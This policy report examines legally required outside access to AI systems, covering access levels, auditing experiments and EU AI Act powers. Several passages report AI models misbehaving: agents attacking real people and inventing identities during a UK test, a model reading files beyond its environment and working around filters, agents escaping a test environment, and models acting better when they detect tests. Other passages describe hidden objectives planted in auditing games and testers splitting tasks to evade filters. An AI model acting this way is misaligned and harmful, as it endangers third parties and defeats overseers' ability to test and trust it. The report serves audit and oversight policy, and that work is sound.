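# Required access to deployed AI systems for outside assessors, vetted researchers and civil society

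## What outside access is and why governments consider requiring it

Outside access to an AI system means that people who do not work for the company behind the system can examine it. An outsider might want to know, for example, how often the chatbot Claude gives users who write in German advice that helps them misuse an illegal drug. The closest public answer is in the *System Card* (2026), a technical report that Claude's maker, the US company Anthropic, published on 1 September 2026 with its model Claude Fable 5.1. Staff sent the chatbot harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, not including German, and 99.53% of the replies gave no help towards the harm. These requests came from a test set, not from users. Anyone can open the chatbot and try a few German prompts, but nobody outside the company can find out how many people ask for such advice, how they word their requests,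 or how often a filter blocks the reply. Anthropic can sample its own traffic, and did so to check its cybersecurity filters.

Most outside examination of AI systems still depends on the company's consent. Some laws, including the EU's AI Act, have begun to require companies to allow some of it, and other governments are considering whether to do the same.

### Who asks for access

An assessor is any outside person or body that examines an AI system, and an auditor is an assessor who checks it against stated criteria. Official assessors work for a government. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government set up in November 2023, tests the most advanced models, often before release. Hired assessors do similar work under contract to the AI company. Trajectory Labs, for example, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get working cyberattacks out of Fable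 5.1. Official and hired assessors usually want to test the system directly, sometimes with its filters off.

A vetted researcher is someone a public authority has approved to receive a company's non-public data for a stated project. For example, a vetted researcher studying drug harm in Germany would ask for a sample of conversations or counts of them, and would have little use for the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that produce its answers).

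Civil society organisations are non-profit bodies independent of government and business, such as rights groups, consumer groups and environmental groups. They often have no contract or official approval, so they rely on what companies publish, what they can learn by using the product as ordinary customers, and what affected people tell them. Published documents allow only limited assessment. For example, *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared one Anthropic system card with four older ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It could assess how transparent and verifiable the documents were, but it did not include tests of the models.

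### The model and the system around it

A model is the trained network alone. A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. A deployed AI system is an AI product or service that people are using. It includes the model and its filters, instructions and interface.

AI products that use the same weights can differ a good deal, as the two in Anthropic's September release do. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has filters that block risky tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser filters, and only people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use it directly.

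Anthropic also ran its harmful-request test in two settings. In one, staff queried the model without added instructions through its API (application programming interface), which lets programs query a system automatically. In the other, they used the claude.ai website, where standing instructions called the system prompt precede each conversation. They then sent harmless requests on sensitive subjects to see how often the model refused when it should have answered.

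| Model and setting | Harmful requests: replies that gave no help | Harmless requests: refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, API alone | 94.67% | 0% |
| Fable 5.1, claude.ai | 99.53% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5, API alone | 96.34% | 0.09% |
| Opus 5, claude.ai | 98.54% | 0.47% |

Fable 5.1's failure rate fell from 5.33% to 0.47% on claude.ai. It did worse than Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's previous release, through the API but better on the website. An assessor who tested only the API would therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one who tested the website, even though both measured correctly. The claude.ai figures still leave out the real-time filters that run in production, so no row in the table describes the complete system. Readers can also learn very little from these figures about products that businesses build on the API, because those businesses write their own instructions.

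Another problem with tests before release is that the public has not used the product yet. In the system card's longer test conversations, another Claude model simulates the user from a written specification. Real users come back for months, act on what they read, combine the chatbot with other tools and ask for things no tester thought of. Companies also change filters and instructions after launch.

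Rare behaviour is hard to catch because a test needs many runs to show it. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it caught the model working around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. If the true rate were one in 10,000, a test of 1,000 runs would have less than a 10% chance of showing the behaviour even once, and testers would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance. A popular chatbot quickly exceeds that number of runs in ordinary use. Other effects don't appear in any single reply. For example, only a study of users over time can show whether people who confide in a chatbot stop seeing their doctor.

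### The case for a legal duty

The argument for outside access starts from what the company knows. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house, and it holds the records of its traffic, filters and internal incidents. The system card is more than 200 pages long and often unflattering, but Anthropic decided what went into it.

The company also decides who else may examine its systems. Outside testers for the September release included the evaluation group METR as well as Trajectory Labs and other firms, all working with Anthropic's agreement. The card gives Anthropic's account of what some of these testers found. Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks of the filters. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that one was work its policy permits, and that in the other ten the testers had split a forbidden task into pieces that the policy allows individually.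 That may well be right, but a reader with only the card cannot check it.

A company can withdraw permission it has given, before its next release or halfway through a project. It can also close the account of a researcher who never had an agreement.

A clean result helps a company sell its product and calms regulators, so the company has a reason to prefer assessors who ask narrow questions. An assessor who hopes to be invited back also has a reason to be lenient. This is an inference from incentives, and Anthropic's conduct does not entirely fit it. In the same card, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model from "very low" to "low", and it disclosed that Mythos 5.1 had exploited a flaw in an outside tester's closed environment to read files beyond it. But outsiders may be unable to tell a candid company from one that hides its worst results.

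A legal duty to provide access would take away at least some of the company's control over who examines its systems, when, and what they examine. It would also penalize companies for refusing, whereas under voluntary access they face only some bad press.

### Mythos 5.1 and the UK institute

AISI's access has always depended on goodwill, which for a long time was real. According to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers access to its systems at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information, and that their findings had led to changes in its defences.

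On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. AISI tested OpenAI's rival model, Astra, that same week. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that on 9 September, while the omission was in the news, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to a different outside institute, which had reviewed security incidents at OpenAI.

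Anthropic gave no reason for leaving AISI out. In its announcement, it said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. Limits on who can use a model need not apply to testers, and Ticong points out that AISI tested Mythos 5 despite a similar restriction.

Later information suggests that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI because of the US government. Four weeks before the release, AISI had published a report on Mythos 5 acting against real people during a test, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) notes that Anthropic had not linked its decision to those findings.

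On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior US official told Politico that the policy applied to every new frontier model and aimed to secure American systems before partners received the models. This explanation fits Anthropic's wording about coordination with the government, but it fits less well with AISI's test of Astra, unless US officials had already finished testing that model. Anthropic declined to comment.

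The company had reason to take such a request seriously. In June, US export controls had barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5*. The same month, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a federal review of advanced models for up to 30 days before release. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the order described participation as voluntary.

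The hold was short. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). The next day the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI would keep its early access. When a reporter pressed him on whether the deal would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). By November, Anthropic's system card for the next Mythos model, Mythos 5.2, had a section on AISI's testing, according to the list of the card's contents in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It is unclear whether the gap covered more than one model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counts a second refusal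 by Anthropic within the month, but Stan, writing the same day, names only Mythos 5.1.

The episode shows the weakness of voluntary access. AISI missed the weeks before launch, when a company can most easily change its safeguards, and it had no right to demand access and nobody to appeal to. But it is a poor example of a company avoiding scrutiny, because other outsiders tested the model and the obstacle seems to have been a foreign government at least as much as the developer. A British law requiring access might only have left Anthropic with conflicting instructions from two governments.

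Government access also does not mean that the public learns anything. The US administration has not published the framework under which it reviews models. One unknown, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*, is whether the framework forbids companies to share models with other governments. Semafor reported that organisations from the left and the right had signed a letter asking for the framework's release.

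### The case against

An outside test can itself do harm, and opponents of a duty got their best example that same summer. In July 2026 AISI gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge with open internet access and some safety filters off. It ran the challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and no longer allows internet access as standard in such tests.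 Still, AISI was perhaps the best-funded government tester in the world, and a law that gave the same powers to dozens of less experienced bodies would spread the risk.

Experts also disagree about how to interpret the results. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the July test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers warn that such reasoning makes bad behaviour in simulations harder to analyse, but they advise evaluators to still treat such behaviour as important evidence. In Anthropic's own simulation, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs and Mythos 5 in roughly 80%. Ticong reports that the company cautioned that the test does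 not predict real-world behaviour. A law requiring such a test would make companies produce a number whose meaning is still disputed.

People will nevertheless trust the number, especially if it carries an official stamp. Fable 5.1's filters flagged essentially all the harmful examples in Anthropic's own cybersecurity test, and another contractor, 10a Labs, got nothing it could turn into a weapon from more than 6,700 prompts. But testers at Trajectory Labs split tasks into innocent-looking pieces, used a second, weaker model for the dangerous parts, and obtained a working exploit in four sessions. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do as much on their own. That may be true, but a certificate for Fable 5.1 alone would not have covered the combination of models, which attackers are also free to use.

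Outside access could also expose secrets. AISI's earlier work with Anthropic involved early safeguards and data on the filters, and anyone who stole such material would learn how to get around the protections. The models themselves are also hazardous. In one test in the system card, Mythos 5.1 developed full software exploits in 245 of 250 trials. Each additional body with access is another place to break into, and a competitor might learn from it how the product works. The White House gave a similar security reason in September.

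A duty to provide access would also be expensive. Trajectory Labs spent its 74 hours on one kind of misuse in one configuration of one model, and Anthropic released a successor in about ten weeks. Companies would need staff, computing power and secure facilities for each round of tests. Much of that cost doesn't depend on a company's size, so it would burden small developers most. The state would have to hire testers from the same small pool of specialists as AI companies.

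Finally, defenders of voluntary access argue that it adapts faster than law. AISI and the companies arranged early access, unreleased configurations and shared findings without a statute. After the July incident, AISI changed its test conditions, and Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened containment, all sooner than a legislature could have acted. Pre-release testing in Britain resumed less than three weeks after the White House's request became public. OpenAI made a related point in June, when it accepted US approval of its customers for a new model but, as O'Brien reports, said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default".

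These objections support different conclusions. Leakage and cost are mainly reasons to limit who gets access, to how much, and where. Speed is a reason to write the right of access into law but leave test methods to guidance that officials can revise. It is a weaker objection than it looks, because access under the voluntary system disappeared as fast as it returned. Immature methods and false reassurance are more serious objections. They apply to voluntary tests too, but a legal duty would increase the number of tests and give their results more authority than they may deserve.

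### What the 2024 workshop asked

On 27 November 2024 the European think tank interface and the Oxford Martin School held a workshop on whether and how governments should mandate outside access to AI systems. According to the event page, interface's *What Third-Party AI System Access Provisions, If Any, Should Be Mandated* (2024), there is broad agreement that outsiders should scrutinise AI systems, but this scrutiny relies largely on voluntary access. Policymakers, technical experts and people from industry, civil society and research institutions discussed what infrastructure, security protocols and eligibility criteria a mandate would need. They also compared possible mandates, from a minimal evaluation before release to access after release for a specific research or compliance purpose. The hosts wanted to inform decisions on mandates, including those under the EU AI Act, but the page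 gives no conclusions from the workshop.

Whether a researcher can answer the question about German-speaking users depends on which of those forms of access they have. A minimal evaluation before release could test the model with German prompts, but it could not measure what users ask or what answers they receive. The researcher would need data from after the launch, but not access to the model's weights.

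## Deciding how much access a question needs

One question about an AI system often contains several smaller ones that need different kinds of access. In the example of drug advice in German, an assessor needs test prompts for one part of the question and usage data for another. To find out whether someone could remove the model's safety training and get worse answers, the assessor also needs to be able to retrain the model. If a law grants "access" without specifying the kind, an assessor may get a kind that doesn't suit the question.

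Recent experiments have measured how much access is enough, and the answer depends heavily on the task. Researchers had long argued about the question without such measurements.

### Access to the model

The public interface is the website or app that customers use. It includes the company's filters and standing instructions, so it suits questions about what an ordinary person sees, such as whether a chatbot gives the wrong voting date. But typing prompts by hand is slow, and the company can change the product during a study.

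Through an API, an assessor can send thousands of prompts and measure how often a behavior occurs and whether it occurs more often for one group than another. The results may not hold for the website, as Anthropic's own figures for Fable 5.1 showed.

Both of these are black-box access, because the assessor sends inputs and sees outputs. A company can give assessors much more useful black-box access than customers get. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) includes in black-box access a version of the model without refusal training, a way to turn the filters on or off, and the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer). With these, an assessor can tell whether a harmless reply came from a filter, a refusal or a lack of ability.

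The next level of access is to output probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, but users see only the token it picks. Suppose a model must answer "approve" or "reject" and gives "approve" a probability of 70%. An assessor who can see the probabilities learns this from one query, while one who sees only the answers would have to repeat the query about 2,000 times to estimate it within two percentage points. The advantage is smaller for long replies, where no single token settles the outcome. Probabilities can also reveal details of the model's architecture, which is one reason companies withhold them.

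White-box access lets an assessor read a model's activations, the numbers its layers produce as it processes a prompt, and its gradients, which measure how small changes to the input or the weights would change the output. The assessor can also fine-tune the model (train it further). These methods can test whether the model internally represents something that it leaves out of its answers, or whether a little retraining restores a dangerous ability. Anyone can use them on an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on a closed model as of January 2026.

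"Grey-box" access falls between black-box and white-box access, but researchers define it differently. Charnock and colleagues count ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box, while Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, reserve fine-tuning for white-box access or something very close to it. A legal text should therefore list the operations an assessor may perform instead of relying on these labels.

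### Access to records and staff

Some questions concern what the company did or what users do, and even full access to the weights would not answer them.

Training data can show where a bias came from, whether the developer used copyrighted or private material, and whether the model was trained on the questions used to test it. Casper and colleagues point to audits of widely used public datasets that found hateful and child-abuse content others had overlooked.

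Usage logs record real use that test prompts miss, but only within the product. For example, they can show that someone received bad medical advice, but not whether that person followed it.

Internal documents, such as test reports and incident records, help establish what a company knew and when. In interviews, staff can explain why they chose one safeguard over another, or why a document is missing. They may be cautious with an outsider, so an assessor should check their answers against the records.

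An assessor working at a company's offices can still have narrow access. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, so they could not test an explanation by running the model again. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from their report.

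Charnock and colleagues treat access to the model, information about it, and time as separate, because plenty of one doesn't make up for a lack of another. They combine the three into access levels (AL), which they propose as an interpretation of the "appropriate" access that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested for |
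|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, including to versions without refusal training or filters; chain of thought | System prompt, outline of training topics, list and performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, models with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Adds output probabilities, fine-tuning and the filters' responses | Adds tool settings and detailed test methods | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
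| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients and direct access to the filters | Adds details of the datasets, full internal test reports and filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | Cases where the decision to release depends on the result |

Companies have often given less time than this. Two outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had under a week. The levels also apply only to tests for dangerous capabilities, and even AL3 does not include usage logs.

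### The 2024 argument for white-box access

Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access and limited documents were not enough for a rigorous audit. When they published their paper, outside audits of the leading systems had relied on only these, as far as the public knew.

Their main reason was that testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so black-box testing can prove that a failure exists but can't prove that none does. The result also depends on the tester's imagination, and a developer who knows the test prompts can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Black-box testers also can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. If they ask a language model to explain a decision, the explanation often doesn't match how the model reached it.

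White-box methods can get around these problems. Testers can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, which is much faster than guessing. Casper and colleagues also give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A black-box tester could find no difference between replies to conservative and liberal users, yet miss one that other prompts would reveal. A white-box tester who found no trace of the user's politics in the model's internals would have stronger evidence that the model doesn't tailor its answers to the user's politics.

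The paper surveys techniques and makes a good case that white-box access allows more of them. This is nearly true by definition, since anyone with the weights can also run black-box tests. The paper did not measure how much each level of access improves an audit, or for which questions. Some of its evidence came from image models, where gradient attacks are easier than on text, and the researchers acknowledged that some black-box attacks on language models were competitive.

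Cen and Alur argued in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that black-box access was the minimum for an informative audit. One advantage they saw was that it lets auditors test how a system behaves, whatever its inner workings. They left open when an auditor needs more, a question Cen returned to two years later with Goyal and Ho.

### Testing the argument on three tasks

Goyal and colleagues simulated auditors by training small neural networks, called probes, to carry out an audit. They varied how far each probe's access extended into the audited model, how many queries or transcripts it had, and its size, which represented the auditor's computing power. They ran every combination 64 times.

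In the fairness task, the probe had to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. A gap of 1 means that one group always gets a yes and the other never does. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data and allowed 4 to 100 queries per estimate. A larger probe cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was large enough to use them. Deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because a fairness gap is a difference between average outputs, and an auditor can see the outputs from outside.

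In manipulation, by contrast, a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to another input, much as a bank might report the decision on a different applicant. The probe had to spot the swapped answers from 1,500 small classifiers. The researchers scored it by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

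Probes with access to only the yes-or-no predictions stayed at about 0.50, regardless of how many queries or how much computing power they had. Adding the model's raw score raised this by 0.08 on average, the last internal layer by another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input by another 0.05, bringing it to about 0.69 averaged over all budgets. Even deep access therefore often left detection unreliable, but the results show that an auditor cannot always make up for shallow access with more queries.

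The lie-detection task used Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models had instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. The probe received the user's question and the model's reply, but not the instructions.

| What the probe had | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no internal layer | 0.90 |
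| 100 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.98 |

Access to one internal layer therefore helped slightly more than having thirty times as many transcripts. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, which added 0.13, while each further layer added 0.01 or less. If this holds more widely, a company could give an assessor most of the benefit of internal access without opening the whole model. But the results differed considerably between models. Probes using only the text scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, and for Mistral, more transcripts could make up for the missing layers.

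The high scores did not carry over to new kinds of lie. With full access and the most data, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, where a model under pressure picks a different answer from its usual one, the scores for Llama and Mistral fell to 0.49 and 0.47. Extra transcripts often lowered scores slightly, perhaps because the probes had learned to recognise the instruction to lie more than the lying itself. An auditor looking for deception in a deployed system rarely knows what form it will take, so 0.67 is probably closer to what a real audit would get.

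A detector with a good AUROC can still flag more honest replies than lies when lies are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 10% of honest replies. If one reply in 100 is a lie, then among 10,000 replies it flags 90 lies and 990 honest replies.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that regulators should set access, data and computing power together, and that an auditor can sometimes trade one for another. The fairness result supports this well, but both it and the manipulation result come from toy classifiers with five input features. The third task covers four open-weight models and one benchmark. The researchers also trained the probes using the right answers, which a real auditor often won't know. Better methods might get more out of the same access. The experiments did not cover weights, training data or usage logs.

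### Looking for hidden behaviour

A fairness auditor knows what to measure, but looking for a problem nobody has described is harder. Researchers study this kind of search with auditing games, in which one team plants a secret behaviour in a model and others try to find it.

In the best-known auditing game, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. They then had four teams investigate the model without telling them the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found it. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the weights and training data found the objective and that the team limited to an API did not. These results are consistent with the case for deeper access, but they come from one model and four teams, and they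 don't separate the value of the weights from that of the data.

Sheshadri and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, repeated the idea on a larger scale and got a different result. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model with various tools and made ten guesses. With chat alone, it found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which was black-box, raised this to 58.0%. White-box tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but on models trained more strongly against confession, the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone.

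These "black-box" tools went beyond what a chat window offers. The best three had a second model write many varied prompts and then made the target continue raw text, write the user's next message, or begin its reply with words the investigator chose. An API that accepts only ordinary chat messages would prevent their use. Requiring an API that supports these tools would be a small demand, and in this experiment that kind of access was more useful than access to the model's activations.

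The agent's poor use of its tools was part of the problem. Once, a white-box tool pointed to features related to competitive programming, which was close to the hidden behaviour of cheating on code tests, but the agent carried on with generic questions. A more capable investigator might get more from the same access. A tool's value also depends on the flaw being investigated. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), which planted biases in clinical models, all three white-box tools helped to find racial bias, but one of them, which alters activations, made age bias harder to find. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether such results apply to flaws that arise by accident in ordinary training.

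### Models that recognise a test

Black-box testing assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. If the model detects the test and behaves better during it, more queries just produce more misleading evidence. This is now the best argument for white-box access, though in 2024 it was at most a minor theme.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six open-weight models. In each one, a simple probe on the activations distinguished test prompts from real conversations, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. At least 93.9% of each model's outputs gave no sign of this awareness, so an assessor who read only the text would nearly always have missed it. The researchers also mention an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

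Recognising a test matters only if it changes what a model does, and there is some evidence that it does. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) reports that the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when researchers removed the passages in which the model reasoned that it was in a test. This required editing the model's reasoning. In Anthropic's Mythos Preview, internal analysis found signs of test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% in what the model wrote.

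Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to have access to raw chains of thought, activations, fine-tuning and, if the company has one, a version of the model adjusted to treat tests as real use. It also wants them to have the same access as the company's own testers unless the company can show this is unnecessary. Apollo evaluates models for AI companies, so it is asking for better conditions for its own work, but the figures support at least the request for chains of thought and activations.

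White-box access alone would not solve the problem. An AUROC of 0.7 leaves many errors. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), changing the activations in a single layer barely altered behaviour in three families of models, even though probes could read the test signal clearly. An assessor may need to intervene in several layers at once, which takes more time and skill than reading one. Assessors without internal access can still compare how a model acts in obvious tests and in realistic tasks, which is why *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) ranks such differences in behaviour first among the kinds of evidence.

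### How many queries are enough

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an AI system that screens loan applications approves men and women at the same rate, and both rates are near 50%. If the auditor submits n independent applications for each group, the uncertainty (variance) of each rate is 0.5 × 0.5 / n, or 0.25/n. The uncertainties of the two groups add up to 0.5/n. The 95% margin of error on the difference is then

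1.96 × √(0.5/n).

With 100 applications per group, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the auditor could easily miss serious discrimination. With 1,000 per group, it is 4.4 points. Getting it down to 1 point takes about 19,200 per group, or 38,400 in all, because halving the margin takes four times as many queries. Even with these sample sizes, the auditor would miss a true gap equal to the margin about half the time. Catching it four times out of five takes roughly twice as many queries.

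A company can therefore meet a duty to provide API access and still make the audit useless by capping the number of queries. At 1,000 a day, the 38,400 queries would take more than five weeks, longer than the 20 business days in AL1. Repeating the comparison in five languages would take half a year, and the company would probably have updated the system by then. A rule should state the smallest difference that an auditor must be able to measure and require the company to allow enough queries to measure it. A margin of two points requires about 4,800 queries per group.

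Auditors can reduce the number of queries they need by choosing them carefully. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that picks each batch of queries where the remaining uncertainty is greatest. In a test of how much better a hate-speech detector worked for some groups than for others, the method needed 144 queries to get within 0.02 of the true gap, compared with 5,956 for ordinary sampling by group. The reduction was smaller for a commercial model that matched biographies to professions, from 1,748 queries to 340. The method needs a large pool of labelled examples to choose from, which not every auditor has. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors share the work by querying the same model with cases from the populations they know and exchanging only the totals. The combined sample is larger and more like the system's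 real users.

However, better data cannot resolve disagreements about what counts as fair. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending in US criminal justice. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool was biased against Black defendants because of racial disparities in its false positives. The developer replied that it was fair by another standard, calibration across groups. They disagreed about the definition of fairness, and neither more queries nor access to the source code would have settled that disagreement.

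### Matching questions to access

Access tends to depend on who the assessor is. In the overview by Vadlamani and colleagues, outside researchers and civil society organisations typically have black-box access, trusted third-party auditors have grey-box access, and regulators have grey-box or white-box access. An assessor can therefore have much more or much less access than a question needs. For each question, the table gives the least access that could produce a useful answer.

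| Question | Minimum access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| What does an ordinary user see in reply to a given prompt? | Public interface | The product may change during the study |
| How often does the system give a certain kind of reply, and do groups fare differently? | API to the deployed system, with enough queries for the required margin | Needs realistic cases and an agreed definition of fairness |
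| How likely is one particular short answer? | Output probabilities, or many repeated queries | Less useful for long replies |
| Could the model help with something dangerous if its safeguards failed? | API to a version without refusal training or filters; fine-tuning if attackers could retrain the model | A failed attempt does not prove that the ability is absent |
| Is the company passing on the model's real answers? | Raw scores, and preferably activations | Detection was weak on average even with both |
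| Does the model have a hidden objective? | API that allows raw text completion and chosen openings for replies; weights and training data for a deeper search | Evidence comes mostly from planted behaviours |
| Does the model behave better when it recognises a test? | Raw chain of thought and activations, with the ability to alter them | Methods are still unreliable |
| Where did a bias or a piece of private data come from? | Training data, or controlled searches of it | Other stages of development may also contribute |
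| How many people ask for harmful advice, and what do they receive? | Usage logs or a representative sample of them | Logs do not show what people do next |
| What did the company know, and how did it respond? | Internal documents and staff interviews | Records may be incomplete |

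## Using laws that require official evaluations or independent audits

Assessors who know what kind of access they need must still find a law that grants it. Many laws that mention audits or evaluations give outsiders no access. They require a company to hire someone to do the assessment, or they allow an official to request documents. Whether a law gives anyone a usable right of access usually depends on five points in its text.

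- Who may enter. The law may name a public authority, an auditor whom the company hires, or a group of people who can apply. If it names only the first two, a university or a rights group has no right of its own.
- What triggers entry. Outsiders can easily check a fixed date or the release of a new model. They can't check a trigger that depends on the company's own view of whether the law applies to it.
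- What the company must show. A right to "documentation" lets the assessor read about the system, while a right to "systems" or "the model" allows tests.
- Who sees the result. An official who receives only the version that the company has redacted may be unable to act on it.
- What refusal costs. The penalty clause should list refusal of access itself, and the fine should exceed what a company might gain by refusing.

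### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act gives deeper access than any of the American laws discussed here, but only to the European Commission, which acts through its AI Office. The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026, and they cover only general-purpose AI models.

Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can start by requesting the technical documentation that a provider (the company that puts a model on the market) has to keep, and any further information it needs to check compliance. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Commission, can ask it to make such a request. The further information could include usage data, so in principle the Commission could ask how many German speakers seek drug advice from a chatbot and what answers they get. It would first have to tie the request to one of the Act's duties, which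 may be difficult for a harm of this kind.

The European Commission's *Article 92* sets out when the AI Office may examine the model itself. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may then act if the information gathered under Article 91 was not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate EU-wide systemic risks from a model in the Act's highest risk class. The second ground applies particularly after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from the scientific panel, but the Office doesn't have to wait for one. The Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards, but the company cannot insist on one to gain time.

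A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing. Article 92 describes the access only briefly, as APIs or other suitable technical means, including source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the European Commission adopted on 20 July, now requires the Commission's decision to list the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access. These can include the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission can demand every level of access that the company's own employees have, and is not limited to those levels.

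The decision can also set minimum requirements for speed and volume. A company therefore couldn't comply while capping queries too low for the test.

Another clause lets the Commission have the company switch off logging of the Commission's evaluators' activity, as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This keeps the company from learning the test prompts or working out what the Commission suspects. But without logs, the company can't easily check what the evaluators did. Companies have a fair reason to want some record, because the UK institute's agents attacked real targets during a test in 2026, so the Commission may need to keep one itself.

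The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. It can find them through an open call, a standing list or public procurement, or take them directly from the scientific panel. It considers their ties to AI companies over at least the previous 12 months, and the company under evaluation can submit objections. Researchers outside government can use Article 92 only through such an appointment, and they would then work on the Commission's questions.

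Under Article 101, a company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings, based on an initial finding that the company broke the Act.

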